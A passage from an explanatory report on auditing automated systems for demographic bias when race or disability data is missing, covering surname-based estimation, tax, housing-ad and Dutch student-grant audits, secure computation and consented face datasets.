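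If one is positive and the other negative, the true gap can lie outside the range. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, but most of that group lives where approval rates are low. The true gap is 10 points, but classification gives 46. With the same figures, weighting gives about 18 and regression gives 115, which is impossible.

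To check the signs, an auditor needs data on some people whose race is known. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, extended the result to differences in error rates and used a small labelled sample for this check. Its limits on voter data were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. Estimation can therefore reduce the number of people an auditor has to ask about their race, although it works best when a few people have been asked.

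Chen and colleagues also tested classification and weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. When they estimated race from addresses alone, classification overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Lenders approved Black applicants less often in mostly Black areas than elsewhere, and classification based its estimate for all Black applicants largely on those areas. Requiring a probability of 90% instead of 50% to assign a race made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified. According to Chen and colleagues, BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine in a legal case against a car-loan company, and the case drew criticism partly because studies had found that the method exaggerated disparities.

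One remedy is to leave out the address, which may affect a loan decision through income and house prices. Fisher and colleagues combined surnames with figures on the racial make-up of each income group. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgages, this reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Estimates without addresses are less precise, so this approach needs a larger sample. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) instead keeps the address and allows for its effect on the decision. It assumes that a surname has no effect of its own once the auditor has accounted for race, address and other recorded facts.

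That assumption is doubtful for a CV-screening tool, because the tool may read the name. If it scores Black applicants with distinctively Black surnames lower than other Black applicants, regression will overstate the racial gap. The regression estimate can still serve as an upper limit, provided the weighted estimate is a valid lower limit.

### Racial disparities in tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues applied the two estimates to about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from first names, surnames and small census areas. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were therefore between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as everyone else to be audited.

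To check that these figures were valid limits, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and gave the other researchers anonymised results. Both covariances were positive. The limits were less reliable for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes, because their gap in the North Carolina data was slightly larger than the supposed upper limit.

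The study's range is wide, but every value in it shows a disparity large enough to justify looking for a cause. The researchers simulated other ways of selecting credit claimants for audit and concluded that much of the gap came from the IRS's policy of prioritizing overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. If the IRS had aimed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants at lower rates than other claimants.

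The maker of the CV-screening tool could judge its own estimates in the same way. It has promised to suspend the tool if the gap exceeds five points, so it would have to do so if the estimated range were 7 to 12 points. If the range were 2 to 9, it would need better data to decide.

Auditors can also calculate limits without assuming anything about the covariances, but these are often too wide to be useful. In the tax study, the limits could not establish whether Black taxpayers faced more or fewer audits. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) combined two incomplete sources, such as a bank's records of savings and occupation and a census table of occupation and ethnicity. They calculated the fairness measure for each possible joint distribution of the three variables. The resulting range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulated cases. However, the experiments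 used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Meta's advertising system

A legal settlement has also used estimated race to measure disparities. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, which owns Facebook, of discriminating in how its algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to address the disparities. The department announced that court oversight would end on 27 June 2026.

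Meta's system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the impressions (single showings of the advertisement), the "variance" is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two shares closer. Meta knows most users' sex because they state it. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes using BISG, and assigns people to a group when the probability reaches 50%.

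The settlement required the variance for estimated race to be 10% or less in 81% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the independent reviewer, confirmed that Meta had met this limit in 85.5% of them between May and August 2024. Guidehouse also tried a 60% cut-off on synthetic data and found a lower average variance than with 50%. It considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice, but common practice does not show how close the estimated gaps are to the real ones. Meta also adds random noise for differential privacy. The noise hardly changed the average, but the variance for one synthetic advertisement ranged from 3% to 14% over 30 runs, so the same advertisement could pass or fail.

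Guidehouse relied on totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system and one without. Meta tells advertisers viewers' region but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which everyone from some regions was Black and everyone from others was white. The system reduced variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same budget. Meta can also meet the target by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same people, because the settlement counts impressions. The system may have reduced racial disparities, but meeting the target is weak evidence that more Black people saw housing advertisements.

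### People and traits the method misses

BISG is least accurate for people whose race does not match what their name and neighbourhood suggest, such as a Black applicant with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb. Marriage and adoption can also give people surnames that reveal little about their background. In the tax study, only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of at least 90%, although the average probability was 12.2%. An auditor who used 90% as the cut-off would miss at least 64% of Black taxpayers, and those left out may well be better off than those included.

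Broad categories hide some groups entirely. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues counted multiracial taxpayers and Black Hispanic taxpayers as non-Black, following the census tables. Meta's system uses the categories African American, Hispanic, White and Other, so it could not detect a problem that affected only Native Americans.

The method doesn't work for disability because surnames carry almost no information about it. Census data show the share of disabled people in each area, but the differences are usually small. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants live in areas where 8% of people are disabled and the other half live where 12% are. If the tool's true gap in rejection rates is 11 points, as before, weighting would give an estimate of 0.05 points. Regression would be right on average if disability alone caused the gap, but its margin of error would be about 45 points in either direction.

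The maker could try to guess disability from employment gaps instead. But the tool may penalise those gaps whether or not the applicant is disabled, so the maker could easily mistake the effect of a gap for the effect of disability. Records of purchases, locations or medical searches might predict disability better, but collecting them would be far more intrusive than asking applicants a yes-or-no question about disability.

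### Whether estimating is less intrusive than asking

Estimating race takes none of the applicants' time and does not make anyone disclose a fact they would rather keep private. The employer already has their names and addresses, and Imana and colleagues point out that anyone with a person's surname and postcode can calculate the same estimate. An auditor also needs only group totals. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) studies methods that could estimate differences between groups while protecting individuals' privacy. According to Guidehouse, Meta keeps neither stated nor inferred race in its user database.

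However, applicants who are never asked cannot refuse, and they cannot correct a mistake they do not know about. Someone who left the ethnicity question blank has some reason to feel that an estimate overrides that choice. A wrong guess does little harm unless it ends up in the applicant's file. Estimates can also cover traits that are dangerous to reveal. *ℓBISG* (2026), a version of the method that uses lists of names for each group, predicts religious sect in Lebanon as well as race in the United States. In a country with a history of sectarian violence, a list of a sect's likely members could endanger people even if many entries were wrong.

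Estimation does not avoid European data protection law either. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information can count as special category data even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A list of applicants' probable ethnic origins therefore probably needs the same legal permission as a list of the ethnic origins they reported themselves.

Estimating race is less intrusive than asking people their race, provided the auditor tells them about the estimate, lets them opt out, calculates the totals away from the hiring team and then deletes the individual probabilities. It becomes more intrusive if the estimates stay on file or the auditor gathers photographs or browsing records to improve them. For traits that people have strong reasons to hide, such as sexual orientation, a voluntary question is better than a guess, even if few people answer it.

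### Reporting incomplete data and New York City's rule

An audit with missing or estimated group data should at least show how much is missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine items for every audit report. They include how many records lack a label, whether labels are missing more often for some groups than others, results for combined groups such as Black women, and how much the findings change when the auditor repeats the audit.

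Tomar's experiments show why repeating the audit matters. In 37.3% of comparisons, hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed which bias-reduction method the audit recommended. With every label present, rerunning the audit with a different random seed and sample changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Tomar kept the true labels for scoring the methods, so the experiments do not show that an auditor can measure a gap between groups without them. An auditor who estimates race should also publish the estimation method, any cut-off, and both the weighted and regression results.

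New York City's Local Law 144 sets stricter limits for hiring tools. Employers may use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The published results must include impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so a group selected at 24% when the top group is selected at 30% has a ratio of 0.8. Tomar notes that the published results must also state how many people's categories are unknown. Auditors may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which would be fewer than 200 of the 10,000 applicants.

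The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, said in its 2023 guidance that a bias audit cannot use imputed or inferred demographic data, so auditors may not fill in the unknown categories with BISG. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, the rules allow test data instead, provided the summary explains why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it.

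The ban is reasonable for a figure that employers must publish. An employer free to choose its estimator could have reported, as in the lending example, a gap of 7.2 points when the true gap was 20. But the rule works poorly when few applicants answer. If 6,000 of the 10,000 leave the question blank, the official ratios describe only the other 4,000, who may have fared differently from the 6,000. The employer can still run BISG on all 10,000 as a separate internal check. If the estimated gap among the 4,000 differs greatly from the estimated gap among all 10,000, the official ratios are probably misleading.

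## Asking people for their characteristics or linking official records

Names and addresses reveal almost nothing about disability, and New York City does not accept guessed race in a published hiring audit. The maker of the CV-screening tool may therefore need the applicants' actual characteristics. It can ask the applicants, or have a trusted body such as a national statistics office look up the characteristics in official records. It can also use cryptography to compute a result while separate parties keep the answers and the decisions. Somebody still has to supply the answers, so cryptography protects a survey or a set of records but does not replace them.

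| Route | Who learns an individual's characteristic | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Whoever runs the survey | Contacting people and often paying them | People who answer differ from those who do not |
| Linked records | The body that links them, which already held the characteristic | Legal permission and waiting time | The records lack the characteristic or sort people into unsuitable categories |
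| Secure computation | Nobody, if the parties do not pool their data | Specialist engineering | Labels are missing or wrong, and nobody can inspect them |

### Surveys and the people who do not answer

The maker could hire a university to write to every applicant before the decisions go out. The university asks only whether the applicant is disabled and stores each answer under a code. The employer later sends the decision for each code, and the university reports how many disabled applicants and how many other applicants were accepted and rejected. Only the university sees individual answers. In the EU, the university would probably need the applicants' explicit consent, since Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

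Many people will not answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Those who answered also differ from US members as a whole. An internal analysis found that about 35% of white respondents and 33% of Black respondents held senior jobs, compared with estimates of about 23% and 22% for a random sample of US members. LinkedIn tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably show its size, and every AI system would have needed its own correction.

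An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants answer. Of these, 500 are disabled, and the tool rejects 380 of them (76%). It rejects 3,700 of the other 5,500 (about 67%), so the gap among people who answer is nearly nine percentage points. The tool also rejects 2,920 of the 4,000 people who do not answer and accepts 1,080, but the employer does not know which of them are disabled.

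If the disabled people among those 4,000 are exactly the ones the tool rejected, the gap for all applicants is 40 points against disabled people. If they are exactly the ones it accepted, the gap is 55 points in their favour. That range is too wide to be useful, but further information narrows it. In the table, a positive gap means the tool rejects disabled applicants more often.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Possible gap |
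|---|---|
| Nothing about people who did not answer | −55 to +40 points |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are disabled | −36 to +20 points |
| In addition, the rejection rate for disabled people who did not answer is within 10 points of 76% | +1 to +12 points |

The auditor might get the number of disabled applicants from a survey that almost all applicants answered in an earlier hiring round. The last row also rests on a judgement, which the auditor should publish. With that judgement, the auditor can conclude that the tool rejects disabled applicants more often, but not that the gap exceeds five points, the level at which the maker promised to suspend the tool. Without it, the auditor would need answers from nine in ten disabled applicants to get an equally narrow range. None of these ranges allows for chance variation or untruthful answers.

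A follow-up can replace the judgement with evidence. The university could randomly pick 400 of the 4,000 people who did not answer and offer them a phone call and a small payment. About 50 of the 400 would be disabled. If nearly everyone replied, the university could estimate the rejection rate among disabled people who had not answered, to within about ten percentage points. But some people stayed silent because they did not want to tell anyone, so the university should accept a second refusal.

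### The Dutch student-grant audit

Linking records avoids non-response because nobody has to answer a question. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked records for an audit of fraud checks by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. From 2012 to 2023, DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. Simple rules gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and how far they lived from their parents. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Staff then went through the list and chose whom to visit at home.

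In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against DUO, and learned that 367 of 376 had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation that DUO then hired to look for bias, gives this as the reason for its investigation. The lawyers' figure suggested a serious problem, but it covered only students who had gone to a lawyer and could not show where in the process the disparity arose. The auditors wanted to measure the share of students with a migration background at each step, and for that they needed data that DUO did not have. The data reached them as follows:

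1. DUO sent Statistics Netherlands its records of students' risk categories, checks, outcomes and objections.
2. Statistics Netherlands linked these to its own data on where the students and their parents were born.
3. It counted students by origin in 1,401 groups, such as university students of a certain age. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.
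4. It gave the tables to DUO and the auditors on 6 May 2024 and published them on 21 May.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. Statistics Netherlands could see each student's origin next to the DUO record, but DUO and the auditors received only group counts. Of the students, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table compares these students with students of Dutch origin.

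| What happened to students in 2014 | How much more likely with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The rules rated them high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff chose them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The rules did not use students' origin, but two of the three characteristics they used were closely associated with it. At the lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Students who lived close to their parents were also much more likely to have a non-European background. The age rule gave younger students higher scores, but students with a non-European background tended to be older, so removing only that rule would probably have made the disparity worse.

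The larger disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit, so an audit of the rules alone would have missed it. Among students the rules had rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused this. Working instructions, such as one to leave out student residences, may have contributed.

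The linked data could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. They made up 86% of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to have misused it, but DUO had also checked them far more often. Random checks could have shown this, but those from 2014 and 2017 covered too few students.

An earlier study by the consultancy PwC used migration figures for postcodes. Officials at the education ministry wrote in their notes, *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), that the disparity now looked even stronger than PwC's study had suggested, although the two methods were not directly comparable.

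#### What followed

The government first responded before it had the linked figures. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, the minister withdrew the risk profiles as soon as the news broke and told DUO to check students at random. He apologised on 1 March 2024, two months before the figures arrived. The figures later showed how large the disparity was and how much of it came from staff decisions.

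The government later decided to repay about 10,000 students. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the repayments at €47 million and the cost of administering them at another €14 million. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a parliamentary motion from April, notes a further plan to pay €2,000 in damages to students whom DUO had fined. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission advised the government in June 2026 to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

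The published counts also let researchers test a method for finding bias without data on origin. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort the 2014 students into clusters with different rates of high-risk ratings. In the worst-affected cluster, the rules rated 50% of students high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. From the linked counts, the researchers estimated that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. This was a fairly easy test, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that the rules used. Without the linked counts, someone would still have had to guess which group the worst-affected cluster represented.

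#### Whether a company could do the same

The maker of the CV-screening tool would find linking harder, because it would need legal permission and a statistics office that has suitable records and is willing to do the work. Few countries have a complete register of disabled people. Benefit records include only people who claim, so an audit based on them would count many disabled applicants as not disabled. Some applicants will not match any record because they have moved or changed their name, and recent migrants may be over-represented among these unmatched applicants. Linking also gives people less say than a survey does. The 248,650 Dutch students whose records were linked could not leave a question blank.

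### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

A company without access to official records can still have labels assigned by people who don't see the results. Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 to find out whether guests' chances of getting a booking differed by race. It gave first names and profile photos to an outside partner, which recorded the race a host would probably perceive, since hosts usually have only the name and photo to judge by.

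Osoba and colleagues list two of the project's safeguards, k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. Under k-anonymity, every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Under p-sensitivity, each group of records with the same identifying details contains at least p different values of the sensitive characteristic, so finding someone's group does not reveal their race.

In December 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Attempts by guests perceived as Black therefore failed almost one and a half times as often. Airbnb made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them reserve without the host's approval.

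### Computing on answers that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation can give an auditor the totals without anyone holding a file of individual answers. Secret sharing is a simple form of this. Suppose three employers use the CV-screening tool, and it rejected 12, 30 and 8 of their disabled applicants. The employers want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own number.

Each employer splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that all three add up to its number, ignoring any hundreds. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two employers.

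| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's number | 47 | 81 | 84 | 12 |
| Shares of B's number | 65 | 9 | 56 | 30 |
| Shares of C's number | 22 | 73 | 13 | 8 |
| Total that each announces | 34 | 63 | 53 | 50 |

Each employer adds up the shares it holds and announces only that total. The three totals give the correct answer, 50. A single share reveals nothing, because it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. However, if B and C cooperate, they can subtract their own numbers from 50 and learn that A's is 12. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because they need only the answer and their own numbers to work it out.

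Measuring an acceptance gap also takes only sums. Each applicant's answer is 1 for disabled and 0 for not disabled. The applicant's web browser splits the answer into two shares and sends one to the tool's maker and the other to a university. Both have a coded list of the applicants the tool accepted. Each adds up its own shares for all applicants, then for the accepted ones, keeping only the last six digits of each total.

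| | Maker's total | University's total | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 412,907 | 588,093 | 1,000 disabled |
| Accepted applicants | 730,518 | 269,682 | 200 disabled |

The tool accepted 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants, so 2,800 of those it accepted are not disabled:

acceptance gap = 2,800 ÷ 9,000 − 200 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 31.1% − 20% = 11.1 percentage points

Neither party learns who is disabled unless they pool their shares. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a trusted third party receives the applicant's answer and splits it, so the applicant still has to trust that party to delete the original. The paper also mentions that the Boston Women's Workforce Council has used secure computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race across employers.

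#### LinkedIn's production system

LinkedIn uses encryption to check its ranking systems for racial bias. Its responsible-AI team holds estimates of US members' race, which come from surname geocoding and the voluntary survey. To protect the people who answered, it changes about 5% of the survey answers at random. The product team holds the rankings and their outcomes. Osoba and colleagues describe the main steps:

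1. The teams encrypt every member's ID with both teams' secret keys. The order of the keys makes no difference, so the teams can match scrambled IDs and then delete them.
2. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a method that allows addition, and multiplication by a known number, without decryption.
3. The responsible-AI team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's race probabilities and adds up the results.
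4. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates an average for each group.

To check the calculation, Osoba and colleagues ran the whole process on 40,000 invented queries with known answers. The results were correct to within 0.0003. This figure does not include errors in the race estimates, which are likely to be much larger.

The company then measured two ranking systems in live use and found no statistically significant racial differences. This is fairly weak evidence of fairness. Osoba and colleagues do not report how many members the measurements covered, and the measurement system reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. When two results are equally precise, the gap between them must be about 40% larger than a standard test at the same confidence level would require. Uncertain race estimates also pull measured differences towards zero.

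Testing and debugging the system cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the encryption protects members much better from a curious employee than from the company itself. An employer and a university, which are managed separately, would offer stronger protection but would probably find the engineering even harder.

### Whether job seekers would share their data

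This works only if applicants agree to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 responses. They explained secure computation with pictures, then ran five rounds in which each person chose between a pair of designs for a fairness audit or rejected both. The designs varied in seven ways, including the payment, the purpose, and who stored the data. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, and also asked people to rank the features directly.

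People ranked privacy protection as the most important feature and payment as the least, but when they chose between complete designs, payment had the most influence, followed by who stored the data and what the audit was for. People may care less about privacy than they say, or they may have felt that every design was safe enough.

Participants also rated individual features. The scores below range from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable) and are not percentages of people who would take part.

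| Feature | Less acceptable option | More acceptable option |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption: 76 | The same, with data split between parties: 86 |
| Storage | Commercial company: 57 | Research centre: 77 |
| Who runs the audit | Developer of the hiring system: 64 | Auditor or regulator: 74 |
| Data collected | Demographic data only: 67 | Also hiring decisions and qualifications: 75 |

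In the last row, people surprisingly preferred the audit that asked for more data. He and colleagues suggest that people saw a clearer benefit when their data could do more to make hiring fair. This suggests that the maker should explain exactly what each answer is for. It does not justify collecting extra data, since EU law still requires strict necessity.

The participants made hypothetical choices and handed over no data about real applications. They had also signed up to a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they may be more willing to share than most applicants. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which design to choose than about how many people would respond. For the CV-screening tool, the results support an audit run by an independent body, with a research centre storing the data and a modest payment for taking part.

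### Wrong categories, small groups and unused results

Encrypting or linking labels does not make them suitable for the audit. In the Dutch data for 2019, the rules rated students with a non-European background high-risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin. But the non-European group combined migrants with the children of migrants. Many migrants had no risk score because DUO did not know where their parents lived, so the combined figure hid the over-representation of migrants' children in the high-risk categories. Students whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

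LinkedIn's six racial categories follow an older US standard with no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. A 2024 revision adds one, and federal agencies must adopt the revision by March 2029. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their system would transfer easily to the EU, where countries differ over which ethnic groups matter and how to define them. The wording of a question also affects who is counted as disabled, since some people with a long-term illness would answer no to "Are you disabled?" but yes to a question about conditions that limit their daily life. The maker should choose the wording that fits its claim before anyone encrypts the answers, because nobody can look through encrypted answers for mistakes.

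Small groups are hard to measure even when every label is right. When a Dutch table reports 30 students out of 40, both figures are rounded, so the real count could be anywhere from 25 to 34 and the real total anywhere from 35 to 44. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members for one of its measurements to get enough data, so opposite effects in two of those groups could have cancelled out. Secure computation can also expose individuals, because an auditor who calculates a total for all applicants, then for all but one, can subtract to learn the excluded person's answer. LinkedIn therefore sets minimum group sizes and requires legal approval for measurements.

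A company can also use any of these methods and then ignore the result. The Dutch audit had some protection against this because Statistics Netherlands routinely publishes the tables it delivers. Officials at the Ministerie van OCW gave the coming publication as a reason to inform parliament, since other people could then analyse the figures. A company that measures its own systems in private faces no such pressure. The maker of the CV-screening tool could create that pressure by agreeing, before the survey starts, that the university will publish the gap whatever the result.

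## Gathering faces, voices and ages for testing

A university running a survey can store each applicant's disability under a code, so that its analysts never learn who gave which answer. A face is harder to protect, because the image the test needs also identifies the person. Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool adds recorded video interviews and uses face recognition to check that the person on screen matches the applicant's identity photo. The software turns each image into a template and compares the templates. It makes a "false non-match" if it rejects the right person and a "false match" if it accepts someone else.

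To find out whether darker-skinned applicants get more false non-matches, the maker needs images of many people, with at least two of each person taken on different days and in different light. Replacing their names with codes gives little protection, since a face search engine may find the names again. Blurring the faces would protect people but leave the software nothing to compare. The software that transcribes the interviews may also make more mistakes with some accents. To check, the maker needs recordings of people with those accents, and anyone who knows the speakers may recognise their voices.

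### From politicians' portraits to lawsuits

*Gender Shades* (2018) used faces that were already public, in the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the portraits by skin type and gender and ran them through three commercial services that guess a person's gender. The services were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points.

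The politicians had not agreed to take part, but the risk to them was small because governments had already published their portraits. Using official portraits also limited the test. Parliaments have few very young members, and the portraits are usually well lit, so the services may do worse on an ordinary phone picture.

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection meant to make face recognition fairer. IBM took about a million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr and added facial measurements, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender. The photographers had shared the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work. These licences cover copyright and do not show that the people pictured consented. NBC News reported that people did not know their photos were in the collection.

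Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law, then sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had obtained IBM's photo collection. A federal judge let most of the case against IBM go ahead. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because their use of the photos had too little connection with Illinois, so the rulings did not establish that such use is acceptable. A tester cannot count on a good purpose being a defence or on a court in another state reaching the same result.

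In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues argued that an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. Measuring errors for a small group requires images of many of its members, who may have the most to fear from surveillance. Publishing the test images lets others check the result, but it also exposes the people in them and lets companies improve on that one test without fixing other faults. An accurate system can also be more dangerous than an inaccurate one if the police use it to follow protesters. This objection is weaker for the interview check, where an applicant could lose the job because of an error.

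### Paying people to take part

For Meta's Casual Conversations dataset, paid actors agreed to let their likeness be used to improve AI, talked on camera about everyday topics, and stated their own age and gender, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021). Annotators labelled the actors' skin type and the lighting. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) reports that the dataset contains 45,186 videos from five US cities.

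When Meta's researchers used the videos to test five prize-winning deepfake detectors, the detectors did worse on people with darker skin. The recordings could not at first be used to test speech recognition because nobody had transcribed them. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added transcripts of all 846 hours, from 3,011 people, and found that error rates sometimes differed significantly by gender and skin tone. Skin tone cannot itself change a voice, but it may be associated with accent or dialect, which the labels did not record.

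About three participants (0.1%) gave their gender as "other", too few to measure anything about that group. Meta's second version, in 2023, covered 5,567 people in seven countries and let them report traits such as disabilities.

#### How Sony built FHIBE

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has the most detailed public record of how a company gathered faces with consent. It contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 adults from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony considered ten data vendors, tried six and hired four, which recruited the participants. An outside ethics board approved the plan.

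Participants took new photos or sent in old ones. They had to sign a consent form. They also had to pass a short English test, because all the project's documents were in English. Sony told them beforehand that strangers might misuse the published pictures, for example to make deepfakes. The vendors paid each person at least the hourly minimum wage of the country where they lived.

People described their own ancestry, pronouns, age and skin tone, and could decline to answer some questions. Sony removed bystanders, number plates, street numbers and similar details from the pictures. It publishes the more sensitive answers, including disability and pregnancy, only as totals. This protects participants, but it means testers cannot use FHIBE to find out whether a system makes more errors for disabled people.

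Anyone in the collection can later withdraw some or all of their data without losing their payment. Sony then publishes a new version and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it, which is why it keeps a list of users. Withdrawal cannot undo research or software that others have already produced with the pictures, and participants had to accept this when they signed.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described the first tests with FHIBE in *Nature* in 2025. Some systems were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers used FHIBE's detailed labels to trace part of the difference to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles. A collection labelled only by gender would have shown the difference but not the part hairstyles played in it. Some models that answer questions about pictures also gave stereotyped replies to neutral questions about a person's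 job.

#### What consent costs and who is left out

Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting the images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was about $74 per photo, or $383 per person, not counting the work of 25 staff. At $30 a photo, just collecting a set as large as Diversity in Faces would cost $30 million. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a set of photos of celebrities and other people scraped from the internet, was ten times larger than Diversity in Faces.

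| Collection | People | Material | How it was gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | 1,270 | 1,270 photos | Official portraits, without asking |
| Diversity in Faces | Unknown | About 1 million photos | Flickr, without asking |
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 100,000 | About 10 million photos | The web, without asking |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Paid participants |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Paid participants |
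| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 photos | Paid participants |

An auditor can test a face-recognition model with far fewer faces than training it requires. With about 1,000 people in each of two groups, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 8%. However, Sony aimed to spread its participants evenly over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which would leave only about 40 people in each. With groups that small, the auditor would have the same 80% chance only if the error rates were 5% and about 27%. Taking six photos of each person helps less than recruiting six times as many people, because the photos show the same face.

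FHIBE includes no children and nobody from California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, and it under-represents older people and people with lighter skin. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for leaving out the four states, but all four have laws on biometric or consumer data, so the rules that let people in Illinois sue IBM may also have kept them out of a dataset collected with consent. Sony also forbids using FHIBE to evaluate certain high-risk workplace applications, so the maker of the interview tool would have to check the terms before testing the tool with FHIBE.

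### Synthetic faces

An image generator can make faces that belong to no real person. For *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated series of faces that varied one trait, such as skin tone or hair length, while keeping the others as constant as possible. People then judged what each face looked like, and the researchers compared those judgements with the output of software that guesses gender.

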